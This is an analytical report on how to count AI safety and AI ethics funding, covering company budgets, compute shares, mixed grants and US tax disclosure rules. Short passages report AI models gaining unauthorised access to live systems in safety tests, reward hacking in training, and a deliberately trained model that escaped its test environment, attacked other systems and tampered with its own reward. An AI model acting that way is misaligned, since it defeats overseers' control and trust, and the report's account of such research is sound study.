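TikTok has given figures for its trust and safety spending several times. In January 2024 its chief executive, Shou Chew, told a congressional hearing that the company would spend more than $2 billion on this work (Allwork.Space, 2025). In July 2025 Leesa-nguansuk quoted the company as saying it spends $2 billion a year. TikTok's general manager in Korea gave the same annual figure that December, according to Asia Business Daily's *TikTok Invests 2.8 Trillion Won Annually in Trust and Safety* (2025).

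The company's stated spending on trust and safety stayed at about $2 billion for almost two years while it cut moderators and automated more of their work. Spending on technology may have replaced the wages, or the figure may be too rounded to show the change. Descriptions of what the money is for have varied. Asia Business Daily's *Global Head of Trust and Safety Briefing* describes it as protecting teenage users and supporting creators, and supporting creators is at least partly a way to promote the business. None of these statements gives a separate amount for AI models.

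TikTok's staff figures are also hard to break down. The company says it has 40,000 trust and safety professionals worldwide, according to Brenda Goh of Reuters. In a report required by California law for the second half of 2025, TikTok gives the number only as "thousands". If the full $2 billion went to 40,000 people, with nothing spent on technology or offices, the average would be $50,000 each. That suggests most of them are moderators and support staff, not AI researchers.

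The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to publish how many content moderators they have for each language. These counts can show whether a platform has enough Polish-speaking moderators, but not how much of the moderators' work concerns AI.

If a total for AI safety included trust and safety, that spending would far exceed everything else in it. Stephen McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, last updated in January 2025, estimates that four AI companies together contribute $32 million a year to AI safety. TikTok's stated trust and safety budget is more than 60 times as large. If just 1% of it concerned the safety of AI models, that $20 million would be almost two-thirds of McAleese's total for the four companies.

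### Estimating a laboratory's budget from its staff

McAleese had no company budgets to add up, so he estimated the companies' contribution as what their safety teams would cost if they were independent non-profits. He multiplied the number of people on each team by a typical salary, then doubled the result to cover the other costs of employing them.

McAleese's factor of two is a rule of thumb based on little evidence. Payroll taxes, health insurance and pensions typically add about 30% to a salary, and offices, travel and computing add more. McAleese checked the tax returns of two non-profits that do safety research and found that total expenses were 1.6 times wages at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and 3.3 times wages at Redwood Research.

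The table shows his inputs, with the cost of each team at the middle of its range.

| Company | Safety team | Median salary | Cost per employee | Cost at midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | 5–20 | $200,000 | $400,000 | $5 million |
| OpenAI | 5–20 | $290,000 | $600,000 | $7.5 million |
| Anthropic | 10–40 | $360,000 | $600,000 | $15 million |
| Conjecture | 5–15 | $150,000 | $300,000 | $3 million |

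The midpoints add up to $30.5 million. McAleese's model draws random values from each range instead, which gives $32 million with a range of $19 million to $54 million. Nearly half of the money comes from Anthropic, where he rounded the cost per employee down from $720,000, which is double the salary.

Changing the overhead factor alone can move the result across most of that range. With the same salaries and midpoint team sizes, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's ratio gives about $27 million and Redwood's gives $55 million. Redwood's ratio may better suit a company that runs many experiments on large models. McAleese considered his estimate conservative because companies such as OpenAI probably spend much more on computing than non-profits do.

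The staff numbers in McAleese's model, which lists 164 employees at Anthropic, are badly out of date. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026) cites the company's filing for a stock market listing, which reports about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 on 30 September 2026. Those figures cover the whole workforce, and the key figure, the size of the safety team in 2026, is still unknown.

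One way to update the estimate is to assume that safety staff grew at the same rate as the rest of the company. McAleese's midpoint of 25 people was about 15% of Anthropic's workforce. The same share of 5,300 is about 808 people, who would cost $485 million a year at $600,000 each. The low and high ends of his range give $194 million and $776 million. These figures are probably too high if the company hired sales and support staff faster than safety researchers, but the true figure would have to be far lower to bring Anthropic's spending back to $15 million.

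Salaries also leave out shares, which are now a large part of what the company pays. Anthropic's filing reports $23.7 billion of stock awards still to be recorded as an expense, over a weighted average period of about 2.1 years. If that were spread evenly over the period and across 5,300 employees, it would be roughly $2.1 million per person per year, several times the $600,000 in the model. Adding that amount for each of 808 safety staff would raise the annual total from $485 million to about $2.2 billion. However, nobody outside the company knows how the awards are distributed, and they are an accounting expense, not cash that could pay for another researcher. Comparisons between companies and charities should therefore state whether they include equity.

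### Who counts as safety staff

Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, show how much the definition of safety work matters. They collected 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024, and sorted each into one category. The largest category, with 31 papers, was "enhancing human feedback", or finding better ways to train models on people's judgements of their answers. Interpretability was second, with 19.

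Training on human feedback began as a safety technique, but it also makes chatbots more helpful and therefore easier to sell. Delaney and colleagues accept that there is no clear boundary between safety research and research that makes AI more capable. If staff time were proportional to the number of papers, leaving out the human feedback category would cut McAleese's $32 million to about $20 million.

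Counting security work as safety has a larger effect. Delaney and colleagues left out technical measures against the theft of AI models, although Anthropic's roadmap includes security among its main safety areas. Adding 150 security engineers for a full year to McAleese's 25 safety researchers, at the same cost per person, would raise his figure for Anthropic from $15 million to $105 million.

### Adding computing power

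Safety research also uses expensive computing power, so a multiple of salaries is a poor estimate of its cost. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that AI companies publish how they divide their computing power. Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

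Converting this percentage into dollars requires knowing the total cost of research computing. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports $8.95 billion in computing and infrastructure expenses for the first half of 2026, but that amount includes running Claude for customers. Safety's 6% would be $537 million if research accounted for all of that spending, and about $54 million if it accounted for a tenth. Even the lower figure, which covers six months, exceeds McAleese's central estimate for four companies over a year. Both figures assume that the July week was typical and that every unit of computing cost the same.

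The percentage is easy to misreport. Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor* put the share of Anthropic's computing resources used for "safety monitoring" at 6% to 12%. According to EconoTimes, the 12% is for research and development carried out by AI, and both of its percentages cover only research computing. Applying 12% to the full $8.95 billion would give $1.07 billion for six months, twice the maximum possible under the 6% estimate.

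The price of computing also differs from what a company gives up by using it for safety. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a laboratory that divides its computing power between customers, safety research and capability research. Extra power for safety can come from customers, who then get less service, or from capability research, which delays better models. In Gan's model, which of these is the smaller sacrifice depends on how much customers stand to gain once the most advanced models are finished. If they would gain a great deal, taking the power from current customers sacrifices less than delaying those models. The same 6% could therefore involve very different sacrifices at two companies, even if they paid the same amount for computing.

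### Anthropic's 150 engineers

Company money is hard to classify even when the company describes the work, as a recent reassignment of staff at Anthropic shows. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a post published on 31 August 2026, that it had redirected roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers also moved from training models to safeguards and security, and the product teams paused most new features.

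The date of the post misled some readers because it came a month after Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during safety tests. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* presented the reassignment as a new response, but the company had begun the effort in early April. Each team could return to its previous work once it met strict criteria, and most had done so by early summer. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* correctly described the move as temporary and part of an earlier push.

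At McAleese's $600,000 per employee, 150 engineers cost $90 million for a year but $22.5 million for three months, so any estimate depends on how long they stayed. Product engineers may earn more or less than the safety researchers he had in mind, and some teams may have stayed longer than three months.

Security spending most plausibly counts as AI safety. Anthropic started a security effort because its Mythos model had become a likely target for well-resourced attackers and its own AI agents had outgrown the existing controls. Restricting access to the files that contain a model keeps them from people who could misuse it, and blocking outbound traffic from computing clusters also helps contain an AI system that tries to escape. But the effort also includes retiring old infrastructure, which any software company might do, and protecting a model from theft also protects a commercial asset.

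Privacy counts as ethics under the classification used earlier for trustworthy AI. Reliability is harder to place. For a product engineer, it often means keeping a service running, which helps customers but addresses neither safety nor ethics, though a reliable monitoring system can also be a safety measure. Some tasks serve several purposes. Anthropic reduced the number of accounts with standing access to systems that contained either models or customer data, a change that could protect against both model theft and privacy breaches.

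Anthropic has not published how it divided the engineers. If they were split equally, 50 people worked on each task and the security work was worth $7.5 million over three months, but there is no evidence that they were. A count restricted to catastrophic risk would also exclude some of the security work. The safest entry in a table of AI safety spending is a range from zero to $22.5 million, with a note that the true amount is probably in between. There is a stronger case for including the researchers who moved to safeguards, but Anthropic did not say how many there were.

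The reassignment may not have increased the company's total spending. It moved salaries from product development to security and later moved most of them back. An estimate based on staff numbers would have included those engineers in May but missed most of them in late summer.

Reorganisations can reduce a category in the same way. Lazar and Nelson's editorial in *Science* mentioned cuts to company teams that dealt with harms from existing AI systems. If a company dismisses such a team, it spends less on AI ethics. If it instead merges the team into a product group and the staff keep testing for bias, much of the work continues even though the label is no longer on the organisation chart.

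### Does in-house money count?

The argument for counting in-house spending is that it pays for real safety work, including some that only the company could do. In February 2026 Anthropic discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after the model showed signs of reward hacking, or earning rewards in training without doing the assigned task. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month, and it flagged problems such as broken tasks or opportunities to cheat in more than 10% of the environments it was using. An outside researcher with a grant could have studied reward hacking but could not have stopped the training run. McAleese also credits companies with important research, including Anthropic's work on interpretability and DeepMind's on models that learn the wrong goal.

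The case against is that the company decides what its researchers study and when they stop. Delaney and colleagues identify three commercial reasons to fund safety research: it can improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful. They expected the companies to neglect work with weaker incentives, such as research on how several AI systems interact and on "model organisms", which are models that researchers train to misbehave so they can study the misbehavior. This work might progress slowly without money from governments or philanthropists.

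Anthropic's later work partly contradicts this forecast. For its August post, the company trained a model on 80 environments that rewarded or allowed cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. This was a substantial model-organism experiment, but one company's project does not show that the whole industry has filled the gap.

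Anthropic's roadmap gives a clearer example of control. In May 2026 the company postponed the deadline for the first phase of its "moonshot" security research from 15 May to 30 September to concentrate on more immediate security improvements. The decision may have been right, and the resources still went to security. But a foundation that had paid for the original project could have objected or asked for its money back.

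Staff have even less power. *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, a critical commentary by Zvi Mowshowitz, discusses the resignation of David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports. Robinson said the companies were not being nearly careful enough. OpenAI also fired three safety researchers that week. These departures are a reason to doubt that OpenAI's spending on safety bought independent judgement, though they do not show that it spent little.

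Anthropic's legal status as a public benefit corporation does not set a minimum budget for safety. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the company must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) argues that Anthropic plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety in the filing so that it sounds more like a normal business.

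The disagreement is partly about what the total should measure. An estimate of how much work companies and charities pay for in each field should include in-house salaries, since many of the people doing that work are company employees, but an estimate of the money that independent researchers can compete for, or that people outside the companies have any say over, should exclude them. The same rule has to apply to both fields. Counting the alignment teams at AI companies but not the same companies' work on fairness and privacy makes safety look better funded than ethics.

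## Grants that serve both agendas

Some grants pay for work on both AI safety and AI ethics, or support an organisation that does both. There are at least four kinds of mixed grant, and each makes the two totals hard to separate for a different reason.

Some grants provide general support to an organisation that works in both fields. For example, the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI could spend its recommended $1.95 million grant from the Future of Life Institute on either field, and only its accounts could show how it divided the money.

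Other grants pay for research that both communities can use, such as interpretability. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a US federal agency, has offered money for this work.

A single programme can also combine several themes. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that owns part of the company OpenAI, has one that covers both engineered pandemics and the effects of AI on young people.

Money can also come from an organisation that passes on another funder's grant, or from a fund that several donors pay into, such as Humanity AI, which ten American foundations have set up. Donors to the same fund may have different aims, and once their money is combined, nobody can tell whose money paid for which project.

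A pooled fund can still serve only one agenda. The Alignment Project, created by Britain's AI Security Institute, supports only research on reducing risks from advanced AI. According to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*, OpenAI's contribution in February 2026 brought the project's total to more than £27 million. All of this is safety money, but OpenAI's $7.5 million is easy to count twice because it belongs to both the company's giving and the fund's total. It could be counted a third time if Renaissance Philanthropy, which administers the grant, also lists it.

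### The National Science Foundation's safety programme

NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) invited American universities and non-profits to compete for $20 million over two years. NSF partnered with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies most of Open Philanthropy's money. NSF planned to fund about nine projects a year: up to five with budgets of at most $800,000 and up to four with budgets of at most $1.5 million.

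NSF used "safety" in a broad sense. It wanted systems that stay reliable in rare or unfamiliar conditions, and ways to detect when they become unreliable. Its examples of failure ranged from crashes and wrong predictions to "competently achieving unintended objectives", a central concern in misalignment research. But it excluded research on defending systems against attackers, which many safety researchers would consider part of their field. It also excluded projects that would make a system safer only by making it more accurate.

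The call also touches on AI ethics. NSF listed healthcare, criminal justice and finance among the uses of AI, and ethics researchers have often studied discrimination in these areas. NSF's list of notions of safety does not include fairness, although NSF did not present that list as complete.

The two agendas overlap most clearly in interpretability research. NSF offered to fund new methods for inspecting "the internal logic of learned models" to find unexpected behaviour that ordinary tests would miss. An ethics researcher could use the same methods to look for racial bias in a model that assesses defendants, but NSF did not give this as a reason for the funding. If every possible use counted, a large part of computer science would belong to both fields. It makes more sense to call a research grant mixed only when the funder or the recipient names both purposes.

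Only one of the first 11 projects, which together were worth $10.9 million, clearly passes that test. Researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles and the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign planned to develop algorithms to assess the safety of AI programs and provide assurance about their behaviour. NSF expected their work to reduce unexpected failures, prevent bias and discrimination, and align AI systems with human values. NSF's summaries of the other ten projects do not mention bias or discrimination.

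NSF's announcement does not give the size of each award. If the awards were equal, each project received about $990,000. Counting half of the mixed project's award as ethics funding would give ethics roughly $500,000, less than 5% of the round. The project summaries are only one or two sentences long, so they could leave out some ethics work. For example, a University of Wisconsin-Madison project on detecting unfamiliar data might study patients from groups that are rare in the training data. Still, nothing in the summaries justifies treating the programme as half ethics.

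The count depends far more on whether safety covers only catastrophic risk. Only two of the summaries, for the UCLA project and a Harvard project on safety in the "near and long term", concern generative AI, which produces text or images. Most of the others deal with robots, self-driving cars, power systems and similar machines. If all the awards were the same size, counting only the two generative AI projects would include about $2 million and leave out $8.9 million. That may be too strict, since methods for safe reinforcement learning (training a system through rewards) could also help with advanced models.

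Open Philanthropy gave $5 million to the programme for NSF to regrant, and filed the grant under potential risks from advanced AI. A post on the AI Alignment Forum, *$20 million in NSF grants for safety research*, presented the whole programme as funding for AI safety research and thanked Open Philanthropy for paying part of it. NSF's $20 million includes Open Philanthropy's $5 million, so adding the two figures counts $5 million twice.

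Subtracting the duplicate still does not show what Open Philanthropy's money paid for, because NSF's announcement does not match projects with funders. One could credit Open Philanthropy with a quarter of every project, including the stress tests of self-driving cars. One could also argue that NSF would have funded research on robots anyway, and that the extra money made the work on generative AI possible.

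### "AI resilience" at the OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation may soon give away more money each year than most of the funders discussed so far. It received a 26% stake in OpenAI when the company restructured in 2025. According to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026), that stake was worth around $130 billion in March 2026, and the foundation planned to invest at least $1 billion that year. The plan covers jobs and community programmes as well as AI safety and health.

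Its earlier giving was much smaller. In 2024 it paid out about $7.6 million, including $1 million to an AI safety fund at the Meridian Institute and $950,000 to the University of California, Berkeley, for research on "superalignment", the problem of controlling AI systems more capable than people. These two grants made up about a quarter of the total.

In October 2025 the foundation pledged a combined $25 billion to health and "AI resilience". It has not said how much each will receive, so none of the money can reliably be counted as safety funding yet. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, leads the resilience programme. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, he explains that OpenAI's early team thought the main problem was the technical one of aligning AI systems. He still considers that work critical but now says society also needs independent research, public infrastructure and new fields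 of expertise. The programme starts with four areas.

| Area | Work it could fund | Agenda |
|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | Detecting outbreaks, protective equipment, cleaner indoor air | Safety where the concern is misuse of AI; otherwise neither |
| Cybersecurity | Defences for important organisations with few resources | Safety where the concern is AI-assisted attacks; otherwise neither |
| Model safety | Independent evaluation and alignment research | Safety |
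| Young people | Research on how AI affects learning, relationships and development | Ethics, and also safety in the broad sense |

Biosecurity is the hardest of these to classify. The foundation worries that AI could help someone design a dangerous pathogen, a concern that fits even the narrowest definition of AI safety. But it wants defences that work against any pathogen, and Observer reports that the programme also covers natural outbreaks. An air filter that removes an engineered virus also removes influenza. Buying such filters could reduce the damage from AI misuse without funding any AI research.

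By the time of Zaremba's essay, the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants. It has published no breakdown by area, so any division is a guess. If $130 million were split equally among the four areas, each would get $32.5 million. Safety funding would then be $32.5 million if only model safety counted, or $97.5 million if biosecurity and cybersecurity counted too. Counting the work on young people as well would bring it to the full $130 million, but the $32.5 million for that work would also count as ethics funding.

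One 2026 digest counts an expected $250 million from the foundation as AI safety money. If all of it went to the resilience programme and was split equally among the four areas, model safety would receive $62.5 million, or $187.5 million with biosecurity and cybersecurity included. The real shares could be very different, especially if the foundation buys equipment or builds public infrastructure in some areas and mainly pays researchers in others.

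What "AI resilience" covers also depends on whether it means the programme or the wider agenda. Zaremba says the economic effects of AI belong to the agenda, but the foundation handles them in a separate programme, Jobs and Economic Futures. Effects on labour are a standard AI ethics subject, so a funding total for the wider agenda would include more ethics money than one for the programme.

The foundation also makes grants that probably belong to neither field. The OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announced $50 million for 163 non-profits on 1 October, an average of about $307,000 each. The recipients provide community services, arts and local journalism, and they will explore how AI can strengthen their work. They may spend the money as they like and do not have to use AI. Some may study AI's harms, but the fund is mainly meant to help communities benefit from the technology.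 Sorting grants by funder would group this money with the foundation's alignment research.

### Humanity AI

Humanity AI is a five-year, $500 million initiative that ten American foundations announced in 2025. Most of its subjects come from AI ethics. The MacArthur Foundation, one of the ten, lists them as democracy, education, humanities and culture, labour and the economy, and security.

The foundations define their "security" theme broadly enough to cover both safety and ethics. They want to hold developers to high standards in everything "from driverless cars to automated decisions about credit and lending". A driverless car that hits a pedestrian is a safety failure in the broad sense, while a lending model that discriminates is an ethics problem. The announcement also mentions national security as a public worry. Each foundation promised only to support one or more of the five themes,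 and the announcement sets no amount for any of them, so a fifth of the $500 million can't be assigned to safety just because one theme is called security.

The $500 million pledge averages $10 million per foundation per year. Some of the money goes into a pooled fund managed by Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors, and the rest is "aligned" grants that the foundations make from their own budgets. The announcement does not specify which grants count as aligned, so Packard's support for the Safe AI Forum may or may not be part of the $500 million.

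Humanity AI announced the pool's first grants, worth $8 million, on 12 May 2026, according to the Mellon Foundation, another of the ten. Ten organisations received $500,000 each. The other $3 million went to AI Civics, a project on ways for communities to have a say in how AI is created and used. The research institute Data & Society leads the project, and its first phase will take place in libraries with the Digital Public Library of America. The table sorts the grants by the purposes the Ford Foundation gave for them.

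| Agenda | Recipients or projects | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics | AI Now Institute; Center for Democracy and Technology; Center on Resilience & Digital Justice; Distributed AI Research Institute; Student Defense; TechEquity; AI Civics | $6 million |
| Both, or too vague to tell | Council on Foreign Relations; Partnership on AI; Pulitzer Center | $1.5 million |
| Neither | Kinfolk Tech | $500,000 |
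| Safety alone | None | $0 |

At least three-quarters of the money therefore went to ethics. The AI Now Institute will study accountability for AI's effects on labour, climate and government, and the Center for Democracy and Technology will defend civil rights. The Distributed AI Research Institute is Timnit Gebru's organisation. Kinfolk Tech uses art and technology to change how people remember the past. Its work is more cultural than research or advocacy on AI's harms, though it could reasonably be counted as ethics.

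The uncertain grants could support either agenda. The Pulitzer Center trains and connects journalists who report on AI, and who might investigate biased welfare software or dangerous capabilities in new models. Partnership on AI brings companies, academics and campaigners together for joint research. The Council on Foreign Relations will analyse AI issues facing the United States and the world. However, Siegel Family Endowment's *Who Controls AI?* describes the Council and Student Defense as organisations that develop practical guidance and give under-resourced schools and policymakers the tools to prioritise equity. By that description, the Council's grant is closer to ethics, and counting it there would raise the ethics share to $6.5 million.

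The foundations set aside another $10 million for an open call, which Humanity AI (2026) launched on 10 September. Applications are open until 21 October, so this money has no recipients yet. Grants will range from $75,000 to $1 million, so the call could fund between 10 and 133 projects.

The rules of Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals* make it likely that most of this money will also go to ethics. The call covers education, labour and culture but not the democracy and security themes. People affected by AI must lead the work, and projects that are mainly research, or that mainly promote AI tools or teach people to use them, are ineligible.

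Technical projects are still eligible if they meet these conditions. Humanity AI's examples include audits to ensure that AI systems work as intended and evaluations that focus on overlooked communities. A group of nurses might commission an audit of hospital scheduling software to check whether it fails and whether it assigns unpopular shifts unfairly. Funding for that audit would be a mixed grant, even though an ethics funder issued the call.

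### "Fairness" and "freedom" at the Survival and Flourishing Fund

On the safety side, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) advises Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of CSER, on which grants to make. In 2024 it added two special tracks, called Fairness and Freedom, to its main grant round. SFF's *S-Process Tracks* calls a society fair when arbitrary facts about people don't avoidably determine their chances in life, and free when people can pursue their own goals without arbitrary interference from those in power.

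The definitions of fairness and freedom both fit AI ethics, which deals with discrimination and concentrated power. But the fund also describes these values as a step towards reducing future risks to humanity, and mentions extinction when introducing them. It created separate tracks because it believes that people associate fairness and freedom with opposite political sides, and that a single panel might therefore neglect one or both.

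In the 2025 round, twelve evaluators estimated how much good additional money would do for each applicant, and Tallinn decided how much weight to give each evaluator. The main track had six evaluators and each of the two special tracks had three. The Fairness track's evaluators were Atoosa Kasirzadeh, Bálint Gyevnár and Irene Solaiman. Kasirzadeh and Gyevnár also wrote the review of the safety literature that appeared earlier. Applicants could ask for consideration in either special track or both, but all three groups of evaluators could consider any eligible application.

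The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* reports $34.33 million in recommendations. The amount for "fairness" depends on how one reads the announcement:

| What counts as fairness funding | Amount |
|---|---|
| Recommendations by the Fairness track's evaluators | $1.8 million |
| Recommendations to applicants that targeted fairness but not freedom | $3.6 million |
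| Recommendations to all applicants that targeted fairness, including those that also targeted freedom | $14.31 million |

The largest figure is about eight times the smallest. The fund warns that evaluators often crossed the boundaries between tracks, which made the distinctions less meaningful.

The "fairness" label is a poor guide to which kinds of organisation received the money. The Fairness evaluators divided their $1.8 million among 21 recipients. The largest share, $318,000, went to the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute with close ties to the safety community. The AI & Democracy Foundation received $195,000. A responsible AI laboratory at Cornell University and FAR.AI, a safety research non-profit, each received $170,000. The main track's evaluators recommended only $63,000 for FAR.AI, so more of its money would be counted under "fairness" than under the main track.

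The "Freedom" label is an even worse guide to ethics funding. Evaluators in that track recommended $13.99 million, far above the fund's estimate of $2 million to $4 million. Their largest recommendation was $1.56 million for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a safety organisation, perhaps because they considered uncontrolled AI a threat to freedom.

Nearly all the grants in the round were general support for an organisation, a team or a researcher's work, so their stated purposes reveal little about whether the money was for safety or ethics. Evaluators recommended $516,000 for Encode, an advocacy group, with $504,000 coming from the Freedom evaluators and nothing from the Fairness evaluators. These figures show which evaluators favoured Encode, but not which of its campaigns the money supported.

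Funding from both sides does not prove that an organisation works on both agendas either, as the Packard and Open Philanthropy grants to the Safe AI Forum show.

About $9.7 million of the round's recommended funding was in matching pledges, which Tallinn pays only if an organisation raises money elsewhere. The Centre for the Governance of AI could claim $0.25 for each outside dollar, so it had to raise about $2.8 million to receive its full pledge of $696,000. The total paid could therefore be well below $34.33 million.

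The special tracks continue in 2026. The *SFF-2026 S-Process Grant Round application announcement* listed September as the expected date for the new recommendations and $10 million to $20 million as the main track's estimated budget.

### Four ways to allocate a mixed grant

The four common ways to allocate a mixed grant are assigning all of it to its main purpose, splitting it equally between safety and ethics, counting it in full under both, and dividing it according to the budget for each.

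Suppose a foundation gives an institute $10 million. The institute plans to spend $7 million testing whether advanced models can carry out cyber-attacks and $3 million auditing hiring software for bias. Suppose also that all other grants in the country total $30 million for safety and $20 million for ethics, a ratio of 1.5 to 1. The table shows how each rule changes that ratio.

| Rule | Safety's share of the grant | Ethics' share of the grant | National totals | Ratio |
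|---|---|---|---|---|
| All to the main purpose | $10 million | $0 | $40 million to $20 million | 2.00 |
| Equal split | $5 million | $5 million | $35 million to $25 million | 1.40 |
| In full on both sides | $10 million | $10 million | $40 million to $30 million | 1.33 |
| By stated purpose | $7 million | $3 million | $37 million to $23 million | 1.61 |

Assigning each grant entirely to its main purpose is quick, and the totals still add up to the money spent. It would cause only a small error for the NSF awards, because ten of the eleven summaries suggest safety alone. But it leaves out every secondary purpose. If safety funders often paid for a little ethics work, the method would understate ethics funding, and counting more grants would not shrink the error.

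An equal split requires no information beyond the fact that the grant is mixed. It suits cases such as the $500,000 for Partnership on AI, where the public description gives no better basis for dividing the money. In the invented example, it moves $2 million from the safety total to the ethics total for no good reason.

Counting a grant in full on both sides instead measures how much money goes to grants with any ethics component. This is useful for finding organisations to study or apply to. The two totals cannot be added together, because they would come to $70 million for the country in the example, which spent $60 million. This method also pulls the ratio between the totals towards 1, because it adds the same amount to both.

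*SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) shows how these rules differ in practice. It assigns each of the 89 organisations in the 2025 round to one or two areas: AI, biosecurity, other global catastrophic risks and everything else. The minimum for an area counts only organisations that work mainly or entirely in it, and the maximum adds the full amount for organisations that have it as their second area. The best guess is the average of the two. For AI, the range is $28.2 million to $30.6 million and the best guess is $29.4 million.

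That average is the same as an equal split. For each of its areas, a two-area organisation adds nothing to the minimum and its full amount to the maximum, so the average includes half of its money. The best guesses for the four areas therefore add up to the $34.23 million in the analysis. The maximums add up to $36.69 million, an overcount of $2.46 million, or about 7%. The overcount is small because few of the grants were mixed. The analysis puts all AI work in a single category, so it cannot show how much went to safety and how much to ethics.

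Dividing a grant by its stated purpose is the most accurate rule if the funder publishes a budget. For general support, one could instead divide the grant in proportion to the recipient's spending in the previous year. If an organisation spent 70% of its money on safety that year, $7 million of a $10 million grant would count as safety funding.

Even a detailed budget can mislead, because organisations can move their other money. If the institute had already planned to spend $3 million of its own on auditing hiring software, the grant might free that money for more tests of advanced models. The foundation's records would correctly show $3 million for ethics, but the institute would do no more ethics work than it had already planned. Someone could detect this only by comparing the institute's whole budget before and after the grant.

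Funders of foreign aid face a similar problem with projects that have several aims. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that collects aid statistics, uses labels called Rio markers to track aid for climate change and other environmental goals. A project scores 2 if the goal is its principal objective, 1 if it is a significant but secondary objective, and 0 if it is not an objective. The score does not show how much of the project's budget serves the goal.

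Anyone who wants a total in dollars must therefore decide how much of a project with a score of 1 to count. If a $10 million irrigation scheme spends $1 million on coping with drought, counting the whole scheme overstates its climate spending by $9 million. Counting 40%, the share the European Union has used for secondary objectives, still overstates that spending by $3 million. But 40% would be too low for a scheme that spent most of its budget on drought.

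Similar markers for AI grants would at least record the secondary purposes that funders now leave out of their databases. The invented grant would score 2 for safety and 1 for ethics. But if an analyst counted principal objectives in full and secondary ones at 40%, the $10 million grant would appear as $10 million for safety and $4 million for ethics. To avoid this overcount, funders would have to publish the split of $7 million and $3 million as well as the scores.

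## Funding that is not disclosed

Most of the grants discussed so far have a named giver and recipient, an amount, and at least a few words about their purpose. For other funding, one or more of these details are missing, and each missing detail causes a different problem for comparing AI safety funding with AI ethics funding.

| Missing fact | Example | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Giver | A charity receives money from an account whose owner stays anonymous | Nobody can sort the money by funder, or tell whether another total already includes it |
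| Recipient | A billionaire gives through a private company that publishes no list of grants | Nobody can sort the money by recipient |
| Amount | A funder leaves some safety grants out of its database | The total is too low by an unknown sum |
| Purpose | An institute that works in both fields receives "general support" | Nobody can sort the money by the work it pays for |

One payment can have several of these gaps. Companies usually disclose neither the size nor a clear purpose of their budgets, so McAleese had to estimate the amounts from staff numbers. What the public learns about a grant depends mainly on the giver's legal form.

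### What American law makes public

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) requires most tax-exempt organisations to file annual returns that anyone can inspect. The IRS's *Public disclosure and availability of exempt organizations returns and applications* explains that the public can see who contributed to a private foundation, which usually gets its money from one person, family or company. Most other exempt organisations can keep their contributors' names private.

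A private foundation's return, Form 990-PF, also shows where its money goes. The IRS instructions for 2025 separate payments from awards by requiring one list of all grants the foundation paid during the year and another of grants it approved that year but had not yet paid. Anyone who adds both lists over several years can therefore count the same grant twice. For example, if a foundation approves $3 million for an institute in December 2025 and pays $1 million in each of the next three years, its returns will list $3 million as approved in 2025 and $1 million as paid in each later year. Adding both lists over the four years gives $6 million, twice the actual grant.

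Foundations must also state each grant's purpose. The IRS does not accept "grant", "contribution", or a bare category such as "scientific", but it gives "for fellowships" as an example of an acceptable entry. A foundation that paid for fellowships in AI policy could apparently write that without mentioning AI.

Public charities, which typically raise money from many sources, file a different return. Under the IRS's *Instructions for Schedule I (Form 990)* (2024), they must list every American organisation that received more than $5,000 from them during the year, with the amount and purpose. Grants abroad go on a separate schedule. Some charities must record a multi-year grant at its present value in the year they make it, so the same $3 million award would appear almost in full in 2025. An analyst who compares a charity's grants with a foundation's payments for that year could find nearly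 $3 million from the charity and nothing from the foundation, even though both had awarded the same grant.

A charity's return gives much less information about where its own money came from. The charity generally reports large contributors to the IRS, but the IRS withholds their names and addresses from the public. If a safety institute that is a public charity received $5 million from an anonymous donor, its public return would show the income but not the donor's name. A donor's name can still become public if it appears in the charity's application for tax exemption.

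Donor-advised funds make the giver even harder to trace. A donor pays money into an account at a sponsoring charity, takes the tax deduction and later advises the sponsor on which charities should receive the money. The sponsor legally owns it. The IRS's *Instructions for Schedule D (Form 990)* (2024) require a sponsor to report the number of these accounts it holds and their combined contributions, grants and year-end value. The Congressional Research Service's *An Analysis of Charitable Giving and Donor Advised Funds* points out that these figures describe the sponsor, not the individual accounts.

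A sponsor still has to list the larger recipients of its grants, so a reader might find that a commercial sponsor gave $2 million to an AI safety institute. The list does not show which account the grant came from. According to Ohio State News' *US regulators scramble to catch up with boom in donor-advised funds*, the public, the charity and even the IRS cannot know for certain who originally gave the money. Critics have proposed new disclosure rules to close this gap.

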